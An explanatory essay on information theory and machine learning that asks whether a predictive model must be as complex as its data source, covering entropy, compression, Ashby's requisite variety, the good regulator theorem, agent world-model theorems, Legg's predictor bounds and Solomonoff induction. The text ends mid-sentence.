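# How much capacity a model needs to predict a data source

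## What it means for a model to match its data

A predictive model uses the data so far to assign probabilities to what comes next. A language model does this for text, a forecasting system does it for weather, and a game-playing program does it when it estimates from the board position who will win. The data come from a separate source, such as people writing, the atmosphere, or two players following the rules of a game. A long-standing question in information theory and machine learning is whether a model must be as complicated as this source to predict its data well.

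A model that predicts well can be simpler or more complicated than the process that generated its data. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby observe in *Predictability, complexity and learning* that forecasters can give the chance of rain in the coming week even if they cannot trace how the temperature will fluctuate, so a useful forecast can be far simpler than the atmosphere. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes this mismatch as one of its starting puzzles. Whether a model must be as complicated as its source therefore depends on how we measure complexity and on whether the prediction has to be the best possible or merely good.

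### Sources, predictors and bits

A *source* is the process that produces the data, described by a probability distribution over sequences. A fair coin is a source that gives every string of n tosses the probability $2^{-n}$. A *predictor* is a procedure that takes the data so far and gives a probability to each possible next symbol, such as the rule "always half heads, half tails". If the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that arrives, the surprise is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. The *loss*, or cross-entropy, is the average surprise per symbol. On a fair coin, the half-and-half rule has a loss of 1 bit, while a predictor that always puts 90 per cent on heads has a loss of about 1.74 bits.

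*Entropy* is the average surprise under the true probabilities. For a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, it is about 0.47 bits per toss. Symbols in a sequence may depend on each other, so the relevant quantity is the *entropy rate*, the value that the average uncertainty about the next symbol approaches as more of the past is known. No predictor can have a long-run loss below the entropy rate. A source that alternates 0 and 1 has an entropy rate of zero, even though half its symbols are 0s and half are 1s.

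Knowing the preceding text can make English much easier to predict. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) started from 4.70 bits per letter for an alphabet of 26 equally likely letters. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14, knowing the previous letter to 3.56, and knowing the previous two to about 3.3. With up to 100 letters of context, he estimated on the order of one bit. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four language models and found that the loss on web text was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters of context, while the loss on poetry seemed to level off. A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. Because the true entropy rate of English is unknown, we can't tell from a language model's loss how far it is from the best possible predictor.

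*Mutual information* measures how many bits, on average, knowing one variable saves in describing another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$ and $H(X|Y)$ is the entropy that remains once $Y$ is known. Two photographs of the same fair coin toss share 1 bit, while two separate tosses share none. The mutual information between a sequence's past and its future measures how much of the future can be predicted from the past.

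Unlike these quantities, which describe distributions, *Kolmogorov complexity* describes a single object. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe two properties that limit its use. Changing the programming language shifts the value by up to a constant, so exact figures for short strings mean little, and no program can compute the value for every string. *Description length*, a more practical related measure, is the number of bits needed to write down a model, or a model together with the data encoded using it. If a 200-bit model compresses a 1,000-bit file to 500 bits, the total description length is 700 bits.

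### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Shannon illustrated the connection between prediction and compression by asking a person to guess a passage letter by letter. In one trial, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash. The result looks like a badly damaged text, but an exact twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the original from it, so the correctly guessed letters do not need to be sent.

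Arithmetic coding does the same thing with probabilities instead of guesses, and it works as follows.

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1. Divide it into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as the probability that the predictor gives to that symbol.
2. Keep the piece for the symbol that actually occurred. Divide it again, using the predictor's new probabilities, and carry on to the end of the sequence.
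3. Send a binary number that pins down the final interval.

Suppose a predictor for a two-letter alphabet gives the letters of "aba" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2 in turn. The first "a" leaves the interval from 0 to 1/2. The "b" takes the top quarter of that, from 3/8 to 1/2, and the last "a" takes the lower half of that, from 3/8 to 7/16. This interval has width 1/16 and contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits begin 0110, so four bits are enough. Because the widths multiply, the code lengths add, giving 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits. In general, a symbol with probability p adds $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and the whole sequence needs an extra bit or two, however long it is. A receiver with the same predictor decodes the sequence by checking at each step which piece of the interval contains the number. The average code length per symbol is the loss, so training a language model to lower its loss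 trains it to compress.

Any compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Each possible next symbol gets a probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits the compressed file grows by when that symbol is added to the original. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, did this with gzip, the everyday file compressor, and used it to continue half-finished images, with noisy results.

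The same experiments show that the loss leaves out the size of the model. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, of a neural network) compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent of its size, compared with 32.3 per cent for gzip. However, the receiver also needs a copy of the model. When Delétang and colleagues counted the weights at two bytes each, the figure for Llama 2 rose to 1,408.9 per cent, because the weights take up fourteen gigabytes. A transformer (the standard neural network for text) with only 3.2 million parameters went from 17.0 to 17.7 per cent, well below both Llama 2 and gzip. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of large models, partly because the same weights could compress far more than one gigabyte, and partly because sending raw weights is inefficient. The sender could instead transmit the training program and let the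 receiver train an identical copy as the data arrives. Still, two models with similar losses can differ enormously in size, and size itself needs a careful definition.

### Four meanings of capacity

People who ask whether a model is "big enough" for its source may have any of four quantities in mind.

*Program length* is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes the same predictions as the model, no matter how long it takes to run. AlphaZero's networks are small by this measure, because the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to regenerate them by repeating all the training.

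*Memory* is the information about the past that the predictor carries from one symbol to the next. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) separates it from the parameters, which stay the same whatever the input is. A recurrent network has a state of fixed size. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers, for example, could in principle hold about 2,000 tokens (words or word pieces) from a vocabulary of 50,000. A transformer keeps an entry for every earlier token in its context, so its memory grows with the length of the input. This difference does not always show in the loss. Mamba models, which have a fixed-size state, predict ordinary text better than Pythia transformers of similar size, yet the Pythia models are much better at finding a number in a phone book placed in their context. Presumably ordinary text seldom requires verbatim lookup of this kind.

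*Bits in the weights* are the information about the source or the training examples that training has stored in the parameters. One way to measure them is to count how many fewer bits it takes to encode a set of facts with the trained model than without it. Parameter count is only a rough proxy. Seven billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits of storage, but a freshly initialised network of the same size takes up just as much and holds no information about its source. Finzi and colleagues warn that writing out the weights can greatly overstate their information content, especially for a large model trained on little data. How many bits a parameter holds has to be measured, and a section below covers this.

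*Computation per prediction* is the number of operations between the input and the probabilities. A conventional network with N parameters uses about 2N operations per token, so this quantity is easy to confuse with parameter count. Looped language models run the same layers several times, so they use more operations per parameter. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), small models that ran their layers four times stored no more knowledge than models of the same size that ran them once. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) instead fixed the computation per token and cut the number of distinct parameters. In its fit, a block run r times was equivalent to about $r^{0.46}$ distinct blocks, so extra passes helped, but four passes through one block matched only about 1.9 distinct ones.

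### A coin, an alternation and a repeated block

Three artificial sources make the differences concrete.

The shortest description of a typical record of a million fair coin tosses is about a million bits long. Grünwald and Vitányi show by counting programs that, among all strings of a given length, a fraction smaller than $2^{-k}$ have a description more than k bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in a million of these records can be shortened by more than 20 bits. Yet the best predictor of the coin just gives heads and tails equal probability on every toss. It is a one-line program that needs no memory or stored weights and does no work beyond printing the same answer each time. Its loss is 1 bit per toss, and no increase in capacity of any kind will lower that. A network that stored the entire record would do no better on the next million tosses. Bialek and colleagues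 distinguish between a random string, which needs a long description, and the process that generates it, which may have a very short one.

The alternating source produces 0101… or 1010… with equal probability. The first symbol carries 1 bit of information and the rest carry none. The prediction rule is again one line ("output the opposite of the last symbol"), but the predictor now needs one bit of memory, which is more than it needed for the coin. The mutual information between past and future rises with this memory requirement, from zero for the coin to 1 bit for the alternating source, whereas the entropy rate falls from 1 bit per symbol to zero.

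The third source is a block of 1,000 coin tosses, generated once and then repeated forever. At least two different predictors can predict this source. One stores the block in its weights and keeps track only of its current position, which takes about 10 bits since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. It makes no errors if it starts at the beginning of the block. The other stores the rule "output the symbol from 1,000 places back" and gives heads and tails equal probability until there is something to copy. Its loss is 1,000 bits on the first pass and zero afterwards, an average of 0.001 bits per symbol over a million symbols.

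| Source and predictor | Program length | Memory | Bits in the weights | Computation per symbol | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, constant answer | one line | none | none | none to speak of | 1 bit per symbol, for ever |
| Alternation, opposite of last symbol | one line | 1 bit | the rule only | one flip | 1 bit |
| Repeated block, stored | about 1,000 bits | about 10 bits | about 1,000 | one lookup | 0 |
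| Repeated block, copied | a short rule | about 1,000 bits | the rule only | one lookup | 1,000 bits |

The thousand bits have to be somewhere, but they can be in the weights or in the memory. If the block is a fixed part of the source, then the source itself takes about 1,000 bits to describe, although its entropy is zero; *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses a distribution concentrated on one complex string to make this point. The copying predictor has a much shorter program than that source, and the price is a one-off loss that vanishes in the long-run average. (If the source draws a new block each time someone starts it, a stored block is useless and copying is the only option left.)

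The copying predictor needs enough memory to store what it copies. Jelassi and colleagues prove this for the closely related task of reading a random string and then reproducing it. A 990-bit state can take at most $2^{990}$ values, but there are $2^{1000}$ possible 1000-bit strings, so a model with that state can reproduce at most about one string in a thousand correctly, however many parameters it has.

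Transformers do learn rules of this kind. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe *induction heads*, attention heads that search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The rule works for any tokens, so it is not a stored table of common phrases, and induction heads are defined by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3 per cent of the attention heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more on such a test, with a few as high as 0.98.

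Matching a single bit is not enough to copy a block of 1,000 random bits, because each value occurs about 500 times. The model has to match a longer run. The bound in *Repeat After Me* puts the chance that a random 1,000-bit string contains the same 30-bit run twice below one in a thousand, and a string twice as long needs a run only two bits longer for the same guarantee. So the copying rule barely grows with the block, while the memory grows in proportion to it. Trained transformers fall somewhat short of this. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Accuracy declined gradually for the transformers, while it dropped to zero almost immediately for the fixed-state models.

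Randomness that never repeats, like the coin's, adds to the loss but requires no structure in the model. If the source repeats the same tosses, the model needs capacity to predict them, because the past then carries information about the future. A model should therefore be compared with the predictable part of its source, not with the total complexity of the data, which includes noise the model doesn't need to match. Each of the four capacities can have a different minimum for matching the predictable part.

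## The law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, produced an early version of the claim that a system must be as complex as whatever it faces. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated it as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The law is about control, not prediction, and it constrains only the range of a system's responses. Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later argued that a good controller must also be a model of what it controls. Their theorem supports much less than that, although later theorems with stronger assumptions come closer.

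### Ashby's law

Ashby starts from a game. A player called D (for disturbance) picks a row of a table. A second player, R (for regulator), sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the two cross is the outcome. R wants to keep the set of possible outcomes small. In a real case, D might be the weather, R the setting of a heater and the outcome the temperature of a room. Ashby's one assumption about the table is that no column contains the same entry twice, so if R always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes.

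The law then follows by counting. An outcome appears at most once in each column, so with c columns it can cover at most c rows. If the table has r rows, R is left with at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby's own example has nine rows and three columns, so R cannot get below three outcomes. Ashby calls the number of possibilities the *variety* and usually measures it as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

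$$V_{\text{outcome}} \ge V_D - V_R$$

Suppose that eight equally likely disturbances each push a dial to a different position from 0 to 7, and that R can either leave the dial alone or turn it back by one. If R leaves even positions alone and turns odd ones back, the dial ends at 0, 2, 4 or 6. No other rule for choosing between the two responses can produce fewer outcomes. The eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety, the two responses have 1 bit, and the four outcomes have 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

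A second form of the law uses entropy, so it also covers disturbances that are not equally likely. Write E for the outcome. The assumption about columns becomes $H(E|R) \ge H(D|R)$, meaning that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Knowing R can only lower the average uncertainty about E, so

$$H(E) \ge H(E|R) \ge H(D|R) = H(D) - I(D;R).$$

The regulator can therefore remove at most as many bits of uncertainty as its response shares with the disturbance. If the disturbance fully determines the response, as with the dial, the shared information is the whole entropy of R, and the lower limit on the dial's entropy is again 3 − 1 = 2 bits. A regulator that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the dial uses both responses equally often, but its response shares no information with the disturbance. The lower limit is then 3 bits, and the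 dial's entropy is slightly higher, at 3.125 bits. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

This is arithmetic about tables, so experiments cannot overturn it, but they can show that a particular table breaks the assumption that no entry repeats within a column. Many real tables do. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many kinds of blows to almost nothing without any action by the tortoise. If an entry can appear up to k times in a column, the limit falls by a further log k. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn point out that a popular version of the law, in which the controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, ignores this term and is false in general. Their example is a bacterium that can only raise or lower its rate of random movement, yet can usually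 reach food and avoid poison in a fairly complicated environment.

### From control to prediction

Heylighen and Joslyn also extend the law from control to modelling, writing that a system can model something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. Ashby's proof does not cover this extension, because it counts only the responses a regulator can give, not the internal machinery that chooses between them.

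Prediction fits Ashby's game in a simple case. Let D be the next symbol of a binary source, R the predictor's guess and E whether the guess was right. For any fixed guess, the two symbols give different results, so the assumption holds. However, the predictor must guess before it sees D, so its guess can carry only the information about D that the past provides. The past provides no information about the next toss of a fair coin, so a predictor that always guesses heads does as well as any other. For the alternating source, two possible guesses are necessary and sufficient to remove all the uncertainty.

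The variety of responses a predictor needs reveals little about how large it must be. A predictor for the repeated block of 1,000 coin tosses also needs only two possible guesses, or 1 bit of variety, but it has to keep about 1,000 bits in its weights or memory. Conversely, a short rule can produce many different responses. In one of Ashby's exercises, the outcome is E = R − 2D, where D is the disturbance and R is the regulator's response. The rule R = 2D + 37 always gives an outcome of 37. If D ranges over a million integers, the regulator needs a million responses, or about 20 bits of variety, but the rule still fits on one line.

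Some attempts to apply the law to neural networks have redefined variety. *Requisite Variety*, a set of lecture slides by Haralick, defines a classifier's variety as the memory taken up by its tables and program, plus a term for its computing time. Haralick says the training set should take up more than ten times this amount, since otherwise the classifier just memorises its examples. With 20 features of 10 values each, a full table of cases has $10^{20}$ cells, which no training set could fill. Splitting the features into four groups of five gives four tables of $10^5$ cells each. Haralick then asks for a million examples per class, which contain 20 million values, compared with 400,000 entries in the tables.

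Haralick's rule may be sensible advice for table-based classifiers, but it isn't Ashby's law, because it sets a maximum for the model rather than a minimum for the regulator. The slides also contain no derivation of the factor of ten. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to Ashby's law, listing requisite variety among four things that people need to be in control. In that paper, requisite variety covers the physical power to intervene, how often a system can act, and whether its decisions make use of that power.

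*Complexity matching* is a different principle, despite its similar-sounding name. In statistical physics, it concerns coupled networks that produce events at irregular intervals, with waiting times that follow a power law. The claim is that two such networks exchange the most information when their power-law exponents are equal. A network of a hundred units and one of a million can have the same exponent, so equal exponents do not imply a minimum size for either network.

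### What Conant and Ashby proved

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) addresses the step from responses to models. The system takes a state s with some fixed probability, and the regulator takes an action r, which it may choose at random with probabilities that depend on s. The state and the action together determine an outcome z. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant: s covers the bird's flight and the gun's behaviour, r is what happens in the hunter's brain, and z is where the shot goes. Conant and Ashby define the best regulator as the one that minimises the entropy of the outcomes. This criterion measures only how consistent the outcomes are, so a hunter who always misses by exactly a metre to the left counts as a perfect regulator.

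The proof is short.

1. Suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
2. Shift a little probability towards whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. This makes the outcomes more uneven, which lowers their entropy. For example, going from 50:50 to 60:40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97.
3. The regulator was already at the minimum, so this is a contradiction. In each state, all the actions that it uses must lead to the same outcome.
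4. The regulator can then drop all but one of these actions without changing any outcome. What remains is a rule that assigns one action to each state.

Such a rule maps states to actions, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, but call them unnecessarily complex. The complexity here consists of choosing at random between equally good actions. They still conclude that model-making is compulsory rather than optional, and that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

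That conclusion does not follow, because a mapping can throw away everything about the system. Suppose the outcome depends only on the regulator's action, not on the system's state. The best regulator then always repeats one action, and the definition above counts it as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and add that they do not count a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. John Wentworth (2021), in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the regulator in the proof observes the state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. It could copy the state to its output and still count as a model. Another post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, describes the result as correct but trivial, which seems fair.

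Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that holds for every good regulator, but the model in it is one that an observer attributes to the regulator. The agent and its environment are deterministic and interact in discrete steps. The agent regulates successfully if, from some starting point, the pair never leaves a set of "good" joint states. An observer can then choose a subset of the good states that the pair never leaves once inside, and interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the subset. The paper proves that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings.

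The theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated its environment's dynamics are. A detective who eliminates suspects as clues come in has beliefs that do change. Both count as having a model, but the doorstop needs no memory, so this theorem doesn't set a minimum capacity either.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator really does have to store a model. In his version, information arrives in two parts. The regulator first receives some data X and stores a summary M of it. Later it receives Y, which determines the task (Wentworth says that Y chooses the game), and it then has to act on M and Y alone. Four conditions matter:

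- The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information from the first part has to last until the decision.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible.
- The later tasks are varied enough. Whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one task has a different best strategy for each.

Under these conditions, M must encode exactly the probabilities of the system's states given X. The smallest summary merges values of X that imply the same probabilities, because the same strategies are best for all of them. It has to keep values that imply different probabilities separate, because some later task will require different strategies for them.

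Suppose, for example, that early weather data put the chance of rain at either 60 or 90 per cent. If the only later task is a bet on rain at even money, the best choice is the same in both cases, so M doesn't need to record which it was. If the later task might also be an offer to sell, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, the regulator should buy at 90 per cent and refuse at 60, so M needs to distinguish them. If tickets could be offered at any price, M has to contain the probability itself.

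This is a real limit on memory that applies under a clear condition. But M matches what the early data reveal about the system, which may be far less than its full complexity. If X is a record of past tosses of a fair coin and the system is the next toss, M can be empty. The limit holds only for a regulator that is exactly optimal. One that treats 60 per cent as 61 will lose less than a cent per ticket on average, and coarser rounding saves more memory but loses more money. The theorem also does not limit the length of the program that computes M from X.

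Wentworth's proof assumes a single best strategy, but he argues that this assumption is only for convenience. He was unsure whether a similar theorem would hold for a regulator with imperfect information if it minimised entropy, as in the 1970 paper. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for this case. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield connects the 1970 paper to computational mechanics, the theory that gives the minimal memory needed for exact prediction.

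### Agents that must handle many tasks

Two theorems about artificial agents also depend mainly on varied tasks. In the first, from *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose regret (its shortfall from the best possible performance) stays low across a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that the agent must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and that the model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal. The intuition, as *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains it, is that the agent has to know how the causes of its utility act, then how the causes of those causes act, and so on. The argument doesn't cover anything that has no influence on the agent's utility.

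Richens and colleagues vary the goals and keep the environment the same. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent observes the state fully, can get from any state to any other, and always acts the same way in the same situation. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

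$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent that performs optimally on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.10. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the optimal agent's bound is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may contain almost no information about rare events.

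The method extracts these numbers from the agent's choices between goals. For example, if an action succeeds with probability 0.7, the agent can be offered a choice between getting at most r successes in ten attempts and getting more than r, and it signals its choice by its first move. At r = 6, the second goal is more likely to be met (65 per cent against 35), while at r = 7 the first is (62 against 38). An optimal agent therefore switches to the first goal at r = 7, which shows that the success probability is around 0.7. Using more attempts makes the estimate more precise.

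The theorem depends on the long horizon. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely. They tested the extraction method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

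Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects that assuming full observation and deterministic behaviour weakens the result, since many real environments hide part of their state and many agents choose at random. He extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ below one half and the estimate is less accurate. He also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, so the agent can be much less general than the original statement suggests.

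Another limitation is that "world model" in the theorem by Richens and colleagues means a table of transition probabilities that someone could work out from the agent's behaviour. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that the agent uses such a table to plan. Evidence about what trained networks represent has to come from looking inside them.

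A predictor of the same environment outputs the transition probabilities directly, so the theorem is hardly needed there. But the theorem also limits how short an agent's program can be. The extraction procedure is the same for every agent, so adding it to a program for the agent's behaviour gives a program for the approximate transition table. The agent's program therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for some table of that accuracy. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table has 2,000 entries. If these are arbitrary numbers, a capable agent must contain them to within the error bound, but if a short rule generates them all, the agent's program can also be short.

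## The shortest program that can predict

The minimum length of a predictor's program depends on how many different sources it has to handle. Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that a very short program can learn to predict some extremely complex sources, but a program able to learn every source up to a given complexity must itself have about that complexity.

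Legg considers only deterministic sources. Each source is a program that writes an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the complexity of the sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of past symbols, outputs a guess for the next one and halts. It *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. It can take any finite time per guess and make any finite number of errors, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. As usual with Kolmogorov complexity, the results hold up to a constant number of bits.

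### Predictors for a single sequence

If a program can generate a sequence, a slightly longer program can predict it without error. The predictor counts the n symbols seen so far, runs the generating program until it has produced n + 1, and outputs the last one. The code for these steps adds a fixed number of bits, so a 10,000-bit generator gives a predictor of 10,000 bits plus a constant.

The predictor can also be much shorter than the generator. Suppose a sequence consists of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. The shortest program that generates it is about a million bits long, because it has to contain the tosses. A predictor that always guesses 0 will be wrong about half a million times and then never again. It would also learn a sequence that starts with a billion tosses, so there is no limit to the complexity of the sequences this one-line program can learn.

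A short predictor can learn a complex sequence without waiting for a simple part, as Legg shows with a random block that repeats forever. The rest of the sequence is about as complex after a thousand repetitions as it was at the start, yet a short copying rule learns it. Legg therefore defines a second measure of complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that learns the sequence, which is close to zero for both this sequence and the previous one.

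### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

No predictor can learn every sequence, because anyone who has the predictor's program can construct a sequence on which it is always wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess on the empty string, and each later symbol is the opposite of its guess after seeing all the symbols before it. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor in a short loop that flips its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

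The construction gives 1111… for a predictor that always guesses 0, and 1010… for one that starts by guessing 0 and then repeats the last symbol. Each sequence is easy to predict with some other short predictor.

Predicting with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The construction then picks whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every symbol of a sequence that another program can predict with no loss. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used essentially this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a general formal method of inductive reasoning. As Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction*, Putnam wanted such a method to detect every computable pattern eventually and to be computable itself, and the construction shows that no method can do both.

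### Covering every sequence up to a given complexity

Legg's main theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The flipping construction gives a sequence ω on which p is always wrong. Since p doesn't learn ω, the complexity of ω must be greater than n. But ω is at most a constant c more complex than p, so

$$K(p) \ge K(\omega) - c > n - c.$$

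For example, if the flipping loop takes 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor will fail on some sequence of complexity 1,100 bits or less. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must be longer than 9,900 bits.

A predictor of almost this length exists. Its program includes one number, h, which counts how many programs of length n or less write endless sequences. For each guess, it does the following:

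1. Run all programs of length n or less in parallel until h of them have written at least one symbol more than the data so far.
2. Discard those whose output disagrees with the data.
3. Take the first remaining program in a fixed order and guess the next symbol of its output.

The predictor uses the number h to decide when to stop waiting for more output. Without h, it could not tell whether a program that is producing no output is stuck or just slow. Programs that get stuck have written only finitely many symbols, so they drop out once the data are long enough. Programs that generate a wrong sequence also drop out, because that sequence differs from the right one after finitely many symbols. From some point on, every remaining program generates the right sequence.

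There are fewer than $2^{n+1}$ programs of length n or less, so h takes at most n + 1 bits to write, plus about $2\log_2(n+1)$ bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000, this comes to about 1,021 bits plus a fixed amount of code. The shortest predictor for all sequences of complexity up to n therefore has a length between n and $n + O(\log n)$, up to a constant.

In the predictor above, these n bits are a count of programs, not a description of any particular source. The lower bound doesn't determine what the bits contain either, and its proof uses only the fact that the predictor is right at least once. A program could meet this far weaker condition by storing slightly more than n random bits and guessing them in order, though it would hardly count as a model of the source.

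### When the lower bound matters

The lower bound comes from requiring one program to learn to predict every sequence in the class. No short program can do that, though each sequence has a predictor hardly longer than its own generator, and sometimes far shorter. A predictor of English text only has to predict English, not every other sequence of the same complexity, so the bound doesn't imply that it must be as complex as the process that produces the text.

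Some single sequences are exceptions and need long predictors. For every n, Legg constructs a sequence of complexity at most $n + O(\log n)$ that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He starts from a program that identifies all the predictors shorter than n bits and always copies the prediction of the one with the fewest errors so far. To identify them, the program must store how many there are, which takes about n bits. The flipping construction then gives a sequence on which this program, and therefore the short predictor with the fewest errors so far, is wrong at every step.

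This forces every short predictor to make infinitely many errors. Suppose there were five predictors and one stopped after 10 errors. The leader would then never have more than 10 errors. But the leader makes an error at every step, and a predictor can no longer lead once it has made 11 errors. After at most 55 steps, no predictor could lead, which is a contradiction.

Sequences that need long predictors are almost impossible to compute. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose generator eventually needs fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the nth symbol. After seeing n symbols, this predictor runs every program of length n or less for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one that reproduces the data. The same proof works with $2^{2^n}$ or any other computable function in place of $2^n$. Sequences that need long predictors must therefore take more steps to generate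 than any such limit allows, so no source that could run on a real computer produces them.

However, this short predictor is useless in practice. After only 50 symbols, it would have to run about $2^{51}$ programs for $2^{51}$ steps each, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps. It also can't find a 1,000-bit generator until it has read 1,000 symbols. Its program can be short because it learns everything about the source from the data, using an enormous amount of computation. A later section considers predictors with limited computation.

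Legg sets no limits on a predictor's running time or the data it learns from. His lower bound therefore also applies to predictors that must be fast or learn from limited data, since these requirements only shrink the set of acceptable programs. But his positive results are weaker because they rely on the same generous assumptions. Half a million errors before the first reliable guess would be unacceptable in most applications, and no program can compute h for every n.

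The assumption of determinism excludes most real data. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, even the best predictor never stops making errors, so it never learns the sequence in Legg's sense. The lower bound is also a worst-case result. The sequence that defeats a predictor depends on the predictor's own guesses, which fits an opponent who can run a copy of the program better than it fits the weather, which doesn't depend on how any forecasting program works.

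### Solomonoff's bound

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for both deterministic and probabilistic sources. It averages the predictions of all computable sources, giving more weight to simpler ones. The complexity of the source limits this predictor's total prediction error rather than the length of its program.

Suppose such a mixture contains only three sources: a fair coin with weight 1/2, the sequence 0101… with weight 1/4, and the sequence 1010… with weight 1/4. The mixture gives the string 0101 a probability of $\frac12 \cdot \frac1{16} + \frac14 = 0.281$, so its total loss on these four symbols is 1.83 bits. It then gives 0 a 94 per cent probability of being the next symbol. If the alternation continues, the total loss approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it, because the mixture's probability for the string never falls below 1/4.

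The same argument works for any list of sources. If the true source has weight w, the mixture gives every string at least w times its true probability, so its total loss exceeds the loss of a predictor that knows the source by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Sterkenburg points out that this bound holds for every sequence, not only on average. Solomonoff's predictor, usually called M, gives a source μ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. Its total extra loss is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is.

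For a source of complexity 1,000, this is at most 1,000 bits over the whole sequence, or an average of 0.001 bits per symbol if the sequence has a million symbols. If the source is deterministic, M also makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses, because each time it guesses wrong, it has given the right symbol a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to the total.

Solomonoff published his own error bound in 1978. In the form given by Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, it is

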